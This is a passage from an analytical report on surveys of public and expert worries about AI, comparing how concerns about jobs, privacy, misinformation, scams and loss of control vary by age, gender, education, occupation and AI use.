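| Environment | Jun–Jul | 67% | 53% | 41% | 35% | 32 |
| Household utility costs | Feb–Mar | 53% | 43% | 31% | 25% | 28 |
| Education and skills | Jun–Jul | 51% | 44% | 37% | 29% | 22 |
| Creative arts | Feb–Mar | 53% | 50% | 38% | 32% | 21 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | Jun–Jul | 63% | 52% | 51% | 43% | 20 |
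| Employment and jobs | Jun–Jul | 69% | 57% | 60% | 50% | 19 |
| The economy | Feb–Mar | 45% | 44% | 32% | 29% | 16 |
| Medical research | Feb–Mar | 25% | 19% | 12% | 9% | 16 |
| Government services | Feb–Mar | 36% | 39% | 23% | 22% | 14 |
| Mental health | Feb–Mar | 53% | 55% | 40% | 41% | 12 |
| Children's safety online | Jun–Jul | 66% | 60% | 63% | 57% | 9 |
| US competition with China | Feb–Mar | 45% | 44% | 45% | 36% | 9 |
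| Privacy and data security | Jun–Jul | 72% | 72% | 68% | 64% | 8 |

The youngest adults were more negative than the oldest in every area. Each survey had 210 to 290 people in those two groups, so any single gap smaller than about 11 points could be chance. But 13 gaps in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. Older people were more often unsure, which explains some of the difference. On jobs, leaving out people who were unsure reduces the gap from 19 points to 16.

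Age groups differ much less in their mix of concerns than in their overall level of concern. The six percentages from June and July add up to 388 points for the youngest group and 278 for the oldest. More young people expect AI to harm employment, but jobs make up 18% of the total in both groups. Privacy and data security make up 19% of the total for the youngest and 23% for the oldest, while the environment makes up 17% and 13%. Older Americans' concerns also lean more towards children's safety.

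Young and old people both worry about privacy, but the young are more opposed to military surveillance using AI. Quinnipiac found that 58% of Gen Z opposed the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes, compared with 36% of Baby Boomers and 29% of the Silent Generation. Gen Z also opposed letting AI select military targets by 69% to 24%, whereas the Silent Generation supported it by 47% to 32%. These answers may reflect trust in the armed forces as much as fear of AI, but they suggest that older people who worry about their data are worried about something other than their own military.

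The education and creativity results suggest that young people may also worry more about cognitive dependency. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 20% of under-30s said chatbots hurt their own creativity, compared with 2% of people 65 and over. Most older people don't use chatbots, but among chatbot users alone, the figures still work out to about 31% and 9%. However, respondents were describing the effect of their own chatbot use, which is different from fearing a catastrophe.

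### Work and unrest in Britain

Young people in Britain expect about as much unemployment as everyone else, but more of them expect it to lead to disorder. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), Opinium added separate samples of 1,002 people aged 16 to 29 and 1,000 university students to its April survey of the public.

| View | Public | Aged 16–29 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
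| Worried about the economic impact of AI job losses | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| AI will cause widespread unemployment | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Widespread job losses would be worse than a normal recession | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| AI will eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest | 22% | 28% | 34% |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs are likely to go within five years | 56% | 57% | 63% |
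| Excited about new job opportunities from AI | 28% | 46% | 56% |

The public sample includes young people, so the table understates the gap between young and old. If people aged 16 to 29 make up about a fifth of the adults surveyed, then roughly 20% of people 30 and older expect unrest, and the gap is closer to eight points than six.

But much of that gap comes from people who gave no opinion. On unrest, 31% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 20% of young people and 10% of students. Among those who gave an opinion, 32% of the public, 35% of young people and 38% of students expected unrest. Students may just be more willing to give an opinion, which would also explain why they more often expect new jobs.

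British students are both more hopeful and more fearful about AI than the public. In Ipsos's international polling, people under 35 were also the most nervous and the most excited about AI. Young Americans show less of this mix of hope and fear. In Annenberg's surveys, under-30s were less likely than over-65s to expect AI to have a positive impact in 11 of 13 areas. American students may resemble British students more than other young Americans do, but Annenberg didn't separate students from other young people.

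In some American polls, young people are more hopeful than older people about AI's effect on the economy. YouGov (2026) found in May that 45% of under-30s thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for all, compared with less than a third of people 45 and over. But in a December 2025 Fox News poll, 54% of voters under 30 expected AI to widen income inequality, compared with 33% of those 65 and over. The same person could hold both views, expecting everyone to gain something and the rich to gain most.

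### What do older people fear?

In June, 59% of Americans 65 and over told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. But four months earlier, only 35% of that age group had told Pew that AI would have a negative impact on society, compared with 48% of under-30s. In Quinnipiac's polling, overall concern hardly differs by age (78% of Gen Z and 82% of Baby Boomers), even though fewer Boomers expect AI to cut jobs.

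One explanation is that older people's concern is vaguer. In Pew's February survey, 21% of those 65 and over weren't sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of under-30s, and 29% of the older group weren't sure how it would affect them personally. When unsure respondents are left out, the age gap in expecting personal harm shrinks from nine points to about three. Older people are also less excited about AI, so even mild unease can put them in Pew's "more concerned" category.

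Another explanation is that the polls leave out what older people fear most. Annenberg didn't ask about weapons, AI escaping human control or scams, and scams are an obvious candidate. The National Council on Aging (2026) polled 750 Americans aged 55 and over about online scams, which it describes as increasingly powered by AI, and AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* found that 51% of people aged 50 and over consider AI insecure or unsafe. Neither survey compares them with younger people. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found that adults aged 60 and over were more likely than those under 30 to expect banks to block online scams (77% against 55%), but that question measures who people hold responsible and covers all scams, whether or not they involve AI.

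The evidence that older and younger people differ in their worry about misinformation is better, but it conflicts. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, which asked voters to describe their concerns in their own words, younger voters were especially likely to mention job loss, while older voters and women were especially likely to mention the erosion of truth. Older people have good reason to bring up fakes, since only 35% of Baby Boomers and 21% of the Silent Generation told Quinnipiac they were confident they could recognise an AI-generated video, compared with 76% of Gen Z. Yet in Annenberg's survey, the oldest adults were 20 points less likely than the youngest to expect AI to harm the accuracy of online news and information.

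The question format could explain why these results seem to conflict. A retired person may mention deepfakes rather than unemployment in an open-ended answer without fearing deepfakes more than a 25-year-old does. Annenberg's ratings support this explanation, because online accuracy accounts for about the same share of worry in both age groups (16% and 15%).

There is little evidence on how fear of losing control of AI varies by age. YouGov's extinction question dates from 2023 and doesn't separate loss of control from other ways AI could cause extinction. A September 2026 Quinnipiac question would be a better test. In that poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. If older people chose AI agents more often than younger people, that would be a difference in how they imagine the harm happening,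 regardless of how worried each group was.

### Age, generation and life stage

A difference between the fears of 25-year-olds and 70-year-olds could come from ageing, life stage or generation. People might become calmer as they get older. They might worry about AI taking jobs while they need one, then stop when they retire. Or people born around 2000 might stay wary of AI all their lives because of what they experienced when young. A single survey can't separate these explanations, because everyone who is 25 in 2026 was born in about 2001. Calling the youngest group "Gen Z" therefore doesn't show that their generation explains their answers.

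In Pew's yearly figures, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who were mostly concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% five years later. It's much more likely that many people who were already adults changed their minds than that a more fearful generation reached adulthood. Five of the 12 ages in that group belong to people who were under 18 in 2021. If the rest of the group had stayed at 31%, about 89% of these newcomers would have to be mostly concerned to bring the average up to 55%. Ageing can't explain a change of that size in five years, so recent events must have affected young people more than others.

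Life stage is a plausible reason, since many younger people are looking for their first proper job. Students are changing their career plans because of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026). King's College London found that 44% of workers aged 16 to 29 thought AI would probably force them to retrain for another career at some point, compared with 16% of those aged 45 to 64. The older workers have fewer years left in which they might need to retrain.

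But people aged 30 to 49 worry most about their own jobs. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 44% of them were worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 29% of under-30s and 8% of people 65 and over. Most of the oldest group weren't working. Among respondents who were, the figures were 48% for ages 30 to 49, 33% for the youngest group and about 30% for the oldest, though the oldest group included fewer than 100 workers. This suggests that retirement accounts for most of the original gap between the youngest and oldest groups.

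Self-interest explains other fears less well. People 65 and over pay utility bills too, but only 25% of them expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, compared with 53% of under-30s. People aged 30 to 49 are the most likely to be raising children, but they were no more worried about children's safety online than people in their twenties or fifties.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask the same people about the same dangers for many years, including before and after they graduate, have children and retire. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, but only four months apart, which is too short for many of them to have changed life stage. Comparing students, workers and unemployed people of the same age, or retired and working 67-year-olds, would be quicker but couldn't detect a generation effect. To detect one, pollsters would have to find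 out whether people born around 2000 are still unusually worried at 45, compared with people born earlier or later at the same age.

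## Do women and men imagine different dangers?

American women are more pessimistic about AI than American men, mostly because fewer women expect it to do any good. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports a February survey in which 5,119 adults judged AI's likely impact over the next 20 years.

| Expected impact | Women | Men | Women minus men (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for society | 11% | 22% | -11 |
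| Negative for society | 43% | 36% | +7 |
| Positive for them personally | 17% | 29% | -12 |
| Negative for them personally | 33% | 27% | +6 |

On both questions, the gap in hope is wider than the gap in fear. Grassini and Sævild Ree found a starker version of this in 2023. In their study, gender made a significant difference to people's hopes for AI but not to their sense of doom, according to Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*

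To find out whether women and men also picture different disasters, researchers have to ask about specific dangers.

### Causes of human extinction

In Britain, men and women differ more clearly over nuclear weapons and climate change than over AI. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Elsey and Moss asked their respondents to list three likely causes of extinction. An OpenAI model sorted the answers into 20 categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand. After climate change, the most common answers were nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Fewer people named asteroids and other cosmic events (25%), natural disasters (10%) or AI (9%).

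Elsey and Moss then used logistic regression, which estimates how each trait changes the odds of an answer while holding the other traits constant.

| Trait | Naming AI | Naming other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men tended to name it more, but there may be no real difference | Men named nuclear weapons more and climate change less |
| Age | No clear association | Being 20 years older lowered the odds of naming climate change by about a quarter |
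| Education | Almost no association | More educated people named nuclear weapons more |
| Ethnicity | People who were neither White nor Asian tended to name it more than White people | The same group named climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics less |
| Vote in 2024 | Reform UK voters tended to name it most | Labour and Liberal Democrat voters tended to name climate change more than Conservative and Reform voters |

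The estimates for AI are imprecise because only about 130 people named it. If equal numbers of men and women took part, a gap of less than about three percentage points (for example, 10.5% of men and 7.5% of women) would be hard to distinguish from chance. So men could be noticeably more likely to think of AI without the study detecting it.

Respondents could give at most three answers, which also complicates the comparison. Elsey and Moss suggest that Reform voters may have named AI more often because they named climate change less often, leaving room for a less obvious answer. Men also named climate change less often, but many of them seem to have named nuclear weapons instead.

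### Sixteen concerns in the United States

Clearer Thinking's American study avoided this problem by having people rate every danger. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that 403 participants, recruited online in October 2025, rated 16 concerns in random order on a scale from 0 to 4. Half read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions did not significantly change the ratings.

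Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most. Job losses came fourth and superintelligence thirteenth. People who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others too (the average correlation was 0.48), so the study used each person's average rating to measure overall concern.

A regression then tested whether 12 traits predicted that average. They included age, gender, education, income, politics, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI. Only gender and spirituality had effects that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Being a woman predicted a score 0.25 higher, apparently in points on the 0-to-4 scale, and spirituality had a coefficient of 0.12. All 12 traits together explained 8% of the variation, so knowing someone's gender helps little in guessing how worried they are.

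Women were more concerned than men about "slaughterbots" (weapons that choose and kill targets without human oversight) and about inequality caused by AI. Both correlations were 0.17, so gender accounted for about 3% of the variation in each rating. Women and men did not differ notably in their concern about superintelligence or about handing more and more control to AI.

These two results are weak evidence that women have a different mix of concerns. The study listed only correlations above 0.15, so women may also have been slightly more worried about several other dangers, as one would expect if they were a little more worried in general. The study also compared 12 traits with 16 concerns, which gave it 192 chances to find a correlation. Both gender results would remain significant after a strict correction for the 16 tests involving gender, but neither would after a correction for all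 192.

Women answering Change Research's poll in their own words were especially likely to mention the erosion of truth. Misinformation was the top concern in Clearer Thinking's study, with no notable gender difference. The question format could explain why the two results differ, as with older people's worries about fakes.

### Opposite patterns in Britain and Türkiye

A much larger British survey found small differences in what women and men worry about. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed a government survey of attitudes to data and AI. The table uses answers from 4,927 people in 2024. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the size and gender balance of each group, assuming everyone answered the question about risks. The last two show how many of the people who named a risk used generative AI for personal purposes at least weekly.

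| Risk from AI | Women who named it | Men who named it | Weekly use among those women | Weekly use among those men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | 39.5% | 36.0% | 11.9% | 18.7% |
| Data privacy | 23.3% | 25.7% | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| Bias | 12.1% | 15.4% | 15.8% | 22.2% |
| Mental health | 10.9% | 8.9% | 13.9% | 33.4% |
| Climate impact | 8.0% | 9.4% | 18.7% | 27.8% |
| All respondents | – | – | 14.7% | 20.4% |

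Women were more likely to name jobs and mental health as risks, and men were more likely to name bias and privacy, but every gap was under four points. On average, women and men named almost the same number of the five risks, which gives little support to the first half of the paper's title.

In Türkiye, women tended to worry more about surveillance, and men, if anything, worried more about jobs. Between July and October 2024, Uğur and Dursun asked 1,151 adults to rate 63 statements from 1 to 5 (*The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, 2025). The statements formed nine scales, four of which appear below.

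| Scale | Example statement | Women | Men | Significant after correction for nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technoparanoia | AI is secretly monitoring society | 3.49 | 3.27 | Yes |
| Fear of revolt | AI may one day act against human control | 3.10 | 2.95 | No |
| Job replacement | AI will cause widespread job losses | 2.83 | 2.95 | No |
| Interaction anxiety | Dealing with AI agents is uncomfortable | 2.70 | 2.91 | Yes |

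A simple comparison of women's and men's general anxiety about AI showed no significant difference. This is the clearest sign that women and men can be about equally worried while worrying about different things, though the differences in what they worry about are small. A randomly chosen woman would have a higher technoparanoia score than a randomly chosen man only about 56% of the time. The technoparanoia scale also covers misuse, so it does not measure fear of surveillance alone.

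Uğur and Dursun recruited through mailing lists, social media, schools and community settings, so their sample may not resemble Turkish adults in general. Data privacy is also a milder worry than secret monitoring. Still, the British and Turkish results are opposite on jobs, and probably on surveillance too, so neither pattern looks like a general difference between women and men.

### Whether and when Swedes expect disaster

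Swedish men were more likely than Swedish women to expect serious harm from AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents said whether and when AI would lead to each of several outcomes. The harms listed were severe, such as a "very large" increase in unemployment and a "very large" deterioration of democracy.

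| Outcome | Expect it at some point | Expect it within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Very large increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% |

Most people who expected mass unemployment or damage to democracy thought it would come within a decade, but most who expected uncontrollable superintelligence thought it would take longer. Only 28.4% expected AI to do every job as well as a human. More people expected machines beyond human control, so some Swedes evidently imagine losing control of an AI that still can't do everything people can.

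Gender did not correlate significantly with when people expected any of the outcomes to happen. The researchers also sorted people into three groups by their pattern of answers, and gender helped predict which group a person belonged to. Optimists (47%) mostly expected medical breakthroughs and better living standards. Ambivalents (42%) also expected medical breakthroughs, but most of them foresaw mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable AI. Sceptics (11%) expected little change of any kind.

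Men had 1.49 times women's odds of being ambivalent rather than optimistic, after adjustment for age, education and knowledge of AI. If the ambivalent and optimistic groups together contained equal numbers of men and women, about 53% of the men and 43% of the women would be ambivalent. Between 65% and 70% of ambivalents expected each of the three dangers, so this result suggests that men expected more danger overall rather than a different one.

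The results may differ because Sweden differs from the United States, but the surveys also asked different questions. Fors Connolly and colleagues asked people what they thought would happen, while Clearer Thinking asked how concerned they were. Worry and expectation can diverge, as they did in Cave and colleagues' British survey, so men could expect harm more often than women and still worry about it less.

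### Why are women more sceptical?

One proposed explanation is that women use AI less and therefore see fewer of its benefits. In the United States, that gap has almost closed. According to Pew Research Center, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot in 2024, compared with 50% and 47% in 2026, though the question's wording changed. Women remain gloomier, but more men still use chatbots daily (27% against 20%) and say they have heard a lot about AI (55% against 41%), so regular use or familiarity could explain part of the difference in outlook.

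But people who use AI are sometimes more worried about it than people who don't. In Türkiye, AI users scored higher than non-users on general anxiety about AI (3.82 against 3.60), and in YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users were more worried about extinction than people who never used AI tools.

Stephany and Duszynski suggest that the influence may also run the other way, and that worry about AI's effects on society may keep women from using it. They note that the gender gap in weekly use is especially wide among people who see AI as a risk to mental health. But the women who named that risk used AI about as often as women in general (13.9% against 14.7%). The gap was wide mainly because the men who named it used AI much more than other men (33.4% against 20.4%). Women who named job displacement or privacy did use AI about three points less than average, which fits the argument better.

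Stephany and Duszynski also compared people aged 18 to 35 in 2023 with similar people in 2024 who were more optimistic about AI's effect on society. Personal use was 20 points higher among the more optimistic women and 16 points higher among the more optimistic men. Only the difference among women was statistically significant, but the two differences are too similar to show that optimism is more strongly linked to use among women. The survey questioned different people each year, so it cannot establish whether optimism leads to use or the reverse.

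There is less evidence that women distrust technology in general. Uğur and Dursun found no gender difference in technophobia, and Turkish women were keener than men to learn about AI. American women are as likely as men to use ChatGPT (44% each) and more likely to own a smartwatch. But Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, found that women were more anxious about AI, viewed it less positively and rated their own knowledge of it lower. They attribute the anxiety partly to stereotypes that discourage women from technical fields and to feelings of inadequacy, so it may not reflect an expectation that AI will harm society.

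The strongest evidence is for risk aversion and exposure to job loss, which Borwein, Magistro and colleagues studied in a survey of about 3,000 Canadians and Americans. Respondents chose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000 (Northeastern Global News, *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*, 2026). The two options are worth the same on average, so the choice shows their attitude to risk. Women were about 11% more likely than men to think AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and the researchers link this to women's greater risk aversion and greater exposure to AI's harms.

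In an experiment, the researchers varied the chance that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. When job gains were certain, women and men supported companies' use of AI about equally. As gains became less likely, women's support fell more sharply, according to the published abstract. Magistro concludes that women's scepticism is about "aversion to uncertainty". But greater exposure to layoffs could produce the same result, because a woman with more to lose has good reason to react strongly to worse odds, even if uncertainty itself doesn't bother her. Telling people that job losses were certain would help to separate the two explanations, since it would remove the uncertainty but not the harm.

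When people described AI's risks and benefits in their own words, women were six to seven points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits were, and another two to three points more likely to be unsure whether there were any or to say there were none. Like Pew's results, these answers suggest that much of the gender gap is in the benefits people hope for.

Job exposure may matter less outside North America. In Uğur and Dursun's survey, people with and without jobs did not differ significantly on any of the nine scales after correction, even the one about AI replacing workers.

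## How do education, occupation and technical knowledge change the picture?

In the United States, fear of job loss rises with education and falls with the use of AI, even though the heaviest users tend to have college degrees. Both findings come from the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over that YouGov conducted for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. Anthropic develops AI, so it has an interest in the finding about use, which readers could take to mean that people stop being afraid once they try AI.

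### Twenty possible harms

YouGov recruited respondents from its opt-in panel and set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each state. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked the ones that concerned them personally and rated their worry about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, so its percentages include people who were only somewhat worried.

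Job loss was the most common worry (64%), followed by cognitive dependency (56%) and misinformation (52%). Criminal use and surveillance also ranked high, but each concerned fewer than half of respondents. AI "going rogue" came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

Questions about a single danger tend to produce higher percentages than questions that list many, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism, which all need a human culprit, rank above an AI that acts by itself.

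### More education, more fear for jobs

Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than those with a high school education or less. Anthropic says this is because AI can already do more of the work that highly educated people do. That is plausible, but people with degrees may also read more news about AI and layoffs.

The education gap in fear of job loss could mean that educated people worry more about AI in general, or that they give jobs more weight. The surveys by Clearer Thinking and by Elsey and Moss fit the second explanation, since education made little difference in them. But both were far smaller than Anthropic's and could have missed a modest effect. The pattern may not hold outside the United States, since the Latin American results on education and job fear are ambiguous.

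### People who use AI worry less, but not about everything

Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss and 46% about cognitive dependency. Among those who never used it at work, the figures were 70% and 62%. Both worries were 16 points less common among daily users, but how common they were relative to each other was almost the same in the two groups.

Anthropic also found that the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the public about every harm on the list. But nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic says this outlook probably explains the difference, so they may have been less worried about AI before they ever used it.

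Annenberg's 2026 surveys, which used a probability-based panel, were less reassuring. Annenberg divided respondents into people who had not used AI in the past month, light users, and heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

| Area (June–July 2026) | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
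|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Employment and jobs, "very negative" only | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Environment | 54% | 47% | 46% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |

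Heavy users were about half as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm the country. They were just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy, though they expected the damage to jobs to be milder. Differences of less than about 10 points between the two groups could be due to chance, so the clearest difference among the specific areas is in education and skills.

Heavy users seem to have a slightly different mix of concerns from non-users. Across the six specific areas, education and skills account for 10% of heavy users' expected harms, compared with 14% of non-users'. Privacy accounts for 22% compared with 19%, and jobs for 19% compared with 16%.

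Annenberg's and Anthropic's findings on jobs differ, perhaps because Annenberg asked what people expected to happen and Anthropic asked what concerned them personally. An accountant who uses AI every day might expect it to eliminate many jobs and still feel sure of keeping her own. But when Annenberg asked people about their own jobs in its February–March survey, worry didn't clearly rise or fall with AI use. Among people who were working, about 46% of non-users, 38% of light users and 42% of heavy users worried about losing work or hours to AI.

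General worry about AI also varies little with how often people use it. In August 2026, 48% of daily users said they were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

### Who fears cognitive dependency?

People who expect significant disruption from losing AI are less likely to worry about depending on it. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. This implies that roughly 43% of those who expected significant disruption worried about dependency, versus about 60% of everyone else.

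Anthropic calls this an anticipatory fear because most people who have it aren't dependent themselves. But they may be worried about other people. Worry was highest among people working in education and in arts and design (61% in each) and lowest in construction (39%), The Decoder reports. In Anthropic's earlier interviews with Claude users, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to have seen cognitive atrophy firsthand, presumably in their students. A teacher who never uses chatbots could have good reason to fear their effect on students, and asking about the teacher's own habits wouldn't reveal that reason.

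The 22-point gap between teachers and construction workers is more than twice the gap in fear about jobs between the most and least educated. Occupation seems to affect which danger comes to mind, but it's unclear how many of these workers expect anything as severe as a society of people who can't think for themselves.

### Exposed workers and frequent users

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses the interviews with Claude users to compare occupations. Claude inferred people's occupations from their answers and judged whether they thought AI was already replacing their role or soon would. Anthropic compared these judgments with each occupation's "observed exposure", the percentage of its tasks that people use Claude for. Software engineers, for example, have high exposure, and elementary school teachers have less.

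For every 10 points of additional exposure, the share of people who felt threatened rose by 1.3 points. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. These results are compatible because few people in any occupation mentioned the threat. An increase from 4% to 12%, for instance, would triple the share and correspond to about 60 points of exposure.

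Early-career workers were also much more likely than senior ones to fear displacement, which fits the British and American evidence that young people are worried about starting a career. Among workers who named a beneficiary of AI's productivity gains, 60% of those early in their careers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals.

These comparisons depend on what people happened to mention. Claude could infer a career stage for only about half of the interviewees, and people in talkative professions could seem more frightened than they are. The interviews included only Claude users, so they can't show how workers who avoid AI feel about their exposure to it.

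That last limitation helps explain why exposure to AI and use of AI can have opposite associations with fear. Exposure describes a job, while use describes what a person does. The next table uses invented figures for 100 programmers and 100 electricians to show how both patterns could appear in the same population.

| Invented group | Daily AI users | Worried daily users | Worried non-users | Worried overall |
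|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 programmers | 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 70% |
| 100 electricians | 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 54 of 90 (60%) | 58% |

In a hypothetical example, programmers are more worried than electricians because more of their work is exposed to AI. But within each trade, daily AI users are calmer than non-users, so 57% of daily users are worried overall, compared with 67% of non-users. Education could have a similar effect in the real data. If postgraduates have more exposed jobs but also use AI more, their AI use may hide part of the fear their jobs create.

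Anthropic suggests that daily users may be calmer because they have learned to work with AI or have discovered its limits. But in its interviews, people whom AI had slowed down were more likely to feel threatened than those it had helped a little. Some of the first group were artists and writers who found AI too rigid for their work but still expected it to take their customers. Among everyone else, fear rose steadily with the reported speed-up. Someone who finishes a two-hour task in 15 minutes has seen that AI is useful, but also that an employer might need fewer people.

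### What AI researchers worry about most

If familiarity with AI reduced fear, or directed it towards particular dangers, the effect should be clearest among people who build and study the technology. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited nearly 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. The respondents worked in 92 countries; 77% were at universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. The response rate was 7.6%, so people with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented.

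The survey's open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth (3.4%).

O'Donovan and colleagues present this as evidence that researchers see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. But they used 51 categories, and several small ones describe parts of the same pathway, so the table combines them. Each total is a maximum because one answer could belong to several categories.

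| Pathway | Categories combined | Share of answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use, incorrect or inappropriate use, fraud | 21.4% |
| Collapse of shared truth | Misinformation, manipulation, difficulty telling AI from humans | 11.4% |
| Loss of control | Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, disempowerment | 10.4% |
| Cognitive dependency | Overuse, uncritical use, loss of skills | 8.6% |
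| Job loss | Jobs | 7.1% |
| Surveillance | Privacy | 4.0% |

Combined in this way, loss of control ranks third, ahead of job loss. The misuse total is probably too high for this pathway, because it includes answers about careless use with no harm intended. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that few respondents described a specific misuse, so it is unclear whom or what they had in mind. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also acknowledges that the 3% figure understates how many researchers worried about controlling AI.

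An earlier survey seems to contradict these results. In 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines soon announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

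O'Donovan and colleagues object that such a question treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. But their own question is also limited, because it allows only one top worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction might reasonably name misinformation instead, because it is already happening. The two surveys measured different things, so neither refutes the other.

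### How researchers compare with the public

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the British public had the same top three choices from a list of negative impacts that Britain's Office for National Statistics had used in 2023: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The team had expected the two groups to have very different opinions. Researchers' fourth choice was reduced social interaction, while the public's was worse customer service.

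Researchers and the British public differed far more about AI's benefits. Less than 1% of researchers thought that AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Much of the gender difference is also about how much good people expect AI to do. The researchers came from many countries, but the answers of those based in Britain were not substantially different.

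American data show a clearer difference between AI experts and the public in which dangers worry them. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 2024 surveys of the two groups.

| Extremely or very concerned about | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |
| Loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
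| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

AI experts were less than half as likely as the public to be highly concerned about jobs, but at least as concerned about inaccurate information. Job loss makes up 13% of the experts' total in the table and 24% of the public's. Women and men in each group had similar levels of concern about jobs, so the gap can't be explained by most AI experts being men.

The experts may have thought AI was further from replacing workers than the public believed, or they may have generalised from confidence in their own careers. Their views could have changed since 2024, especially because developers have been among the workers most exposed to AI.

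An older comparison, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), covered more severe dangers. In October 2023, 118 authors of machine-learning papers and 396 registered US voters rated 18 risks, ranging from biased hiring and loss of privacy to terrorist attacks, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. They estimated the percentage likelihood of each within "a decade or two" and rated its impact from negligible to catastrophic.

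Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. If the statistical model used its standard scale, the average gap in likelihood was equivalent to experts giving 50% and voters about 58%. The gap in impact was equivalent to experts giving 50 points out of 100 and voters 66. Both groups still ranked the risks in a similar order. They considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but far more damaging if they happened.

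This agreement had two notable exceptions. Voters considered misuse, such as terrorists building weapons with AI, especially damaging. They also rated existential risks as more likely than experts did, and the gap was about twice the average.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also examined how ratings of different risks were correlated. Voters who thought misuse likely tended to think geopolitical dangers likely too, and those who expected geopolitical dangers tended to expect catastrophes. Experts' ratings of these risks were less closely correlated. Voters may have been imagining a chain of events in which an attack leads to war and war to collapse, or a general sense of alarm may have raised all their ratings. The correlations can't show which explanation is right.

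The team emailed 8,000 people and offered $50 to recruit the experts, but only 118 finished the survey. Of these, 99 were men, and the group's average age was 32, compared with 44 for the voters. Some of the gap between experts and voters could be due to gender or age instead of technical knowledge.

### Does technical training change the mix or the level?

Technical experts are less worried overall than the public, and jobs make up a smaller part of their worry. However, people who choose a career in AI were probably more hopeful about it from the start. Technical training has no consistent effect on worry about loss of control, which seems to depend more on what people have learned about AI's future than on how well they understand the technology.

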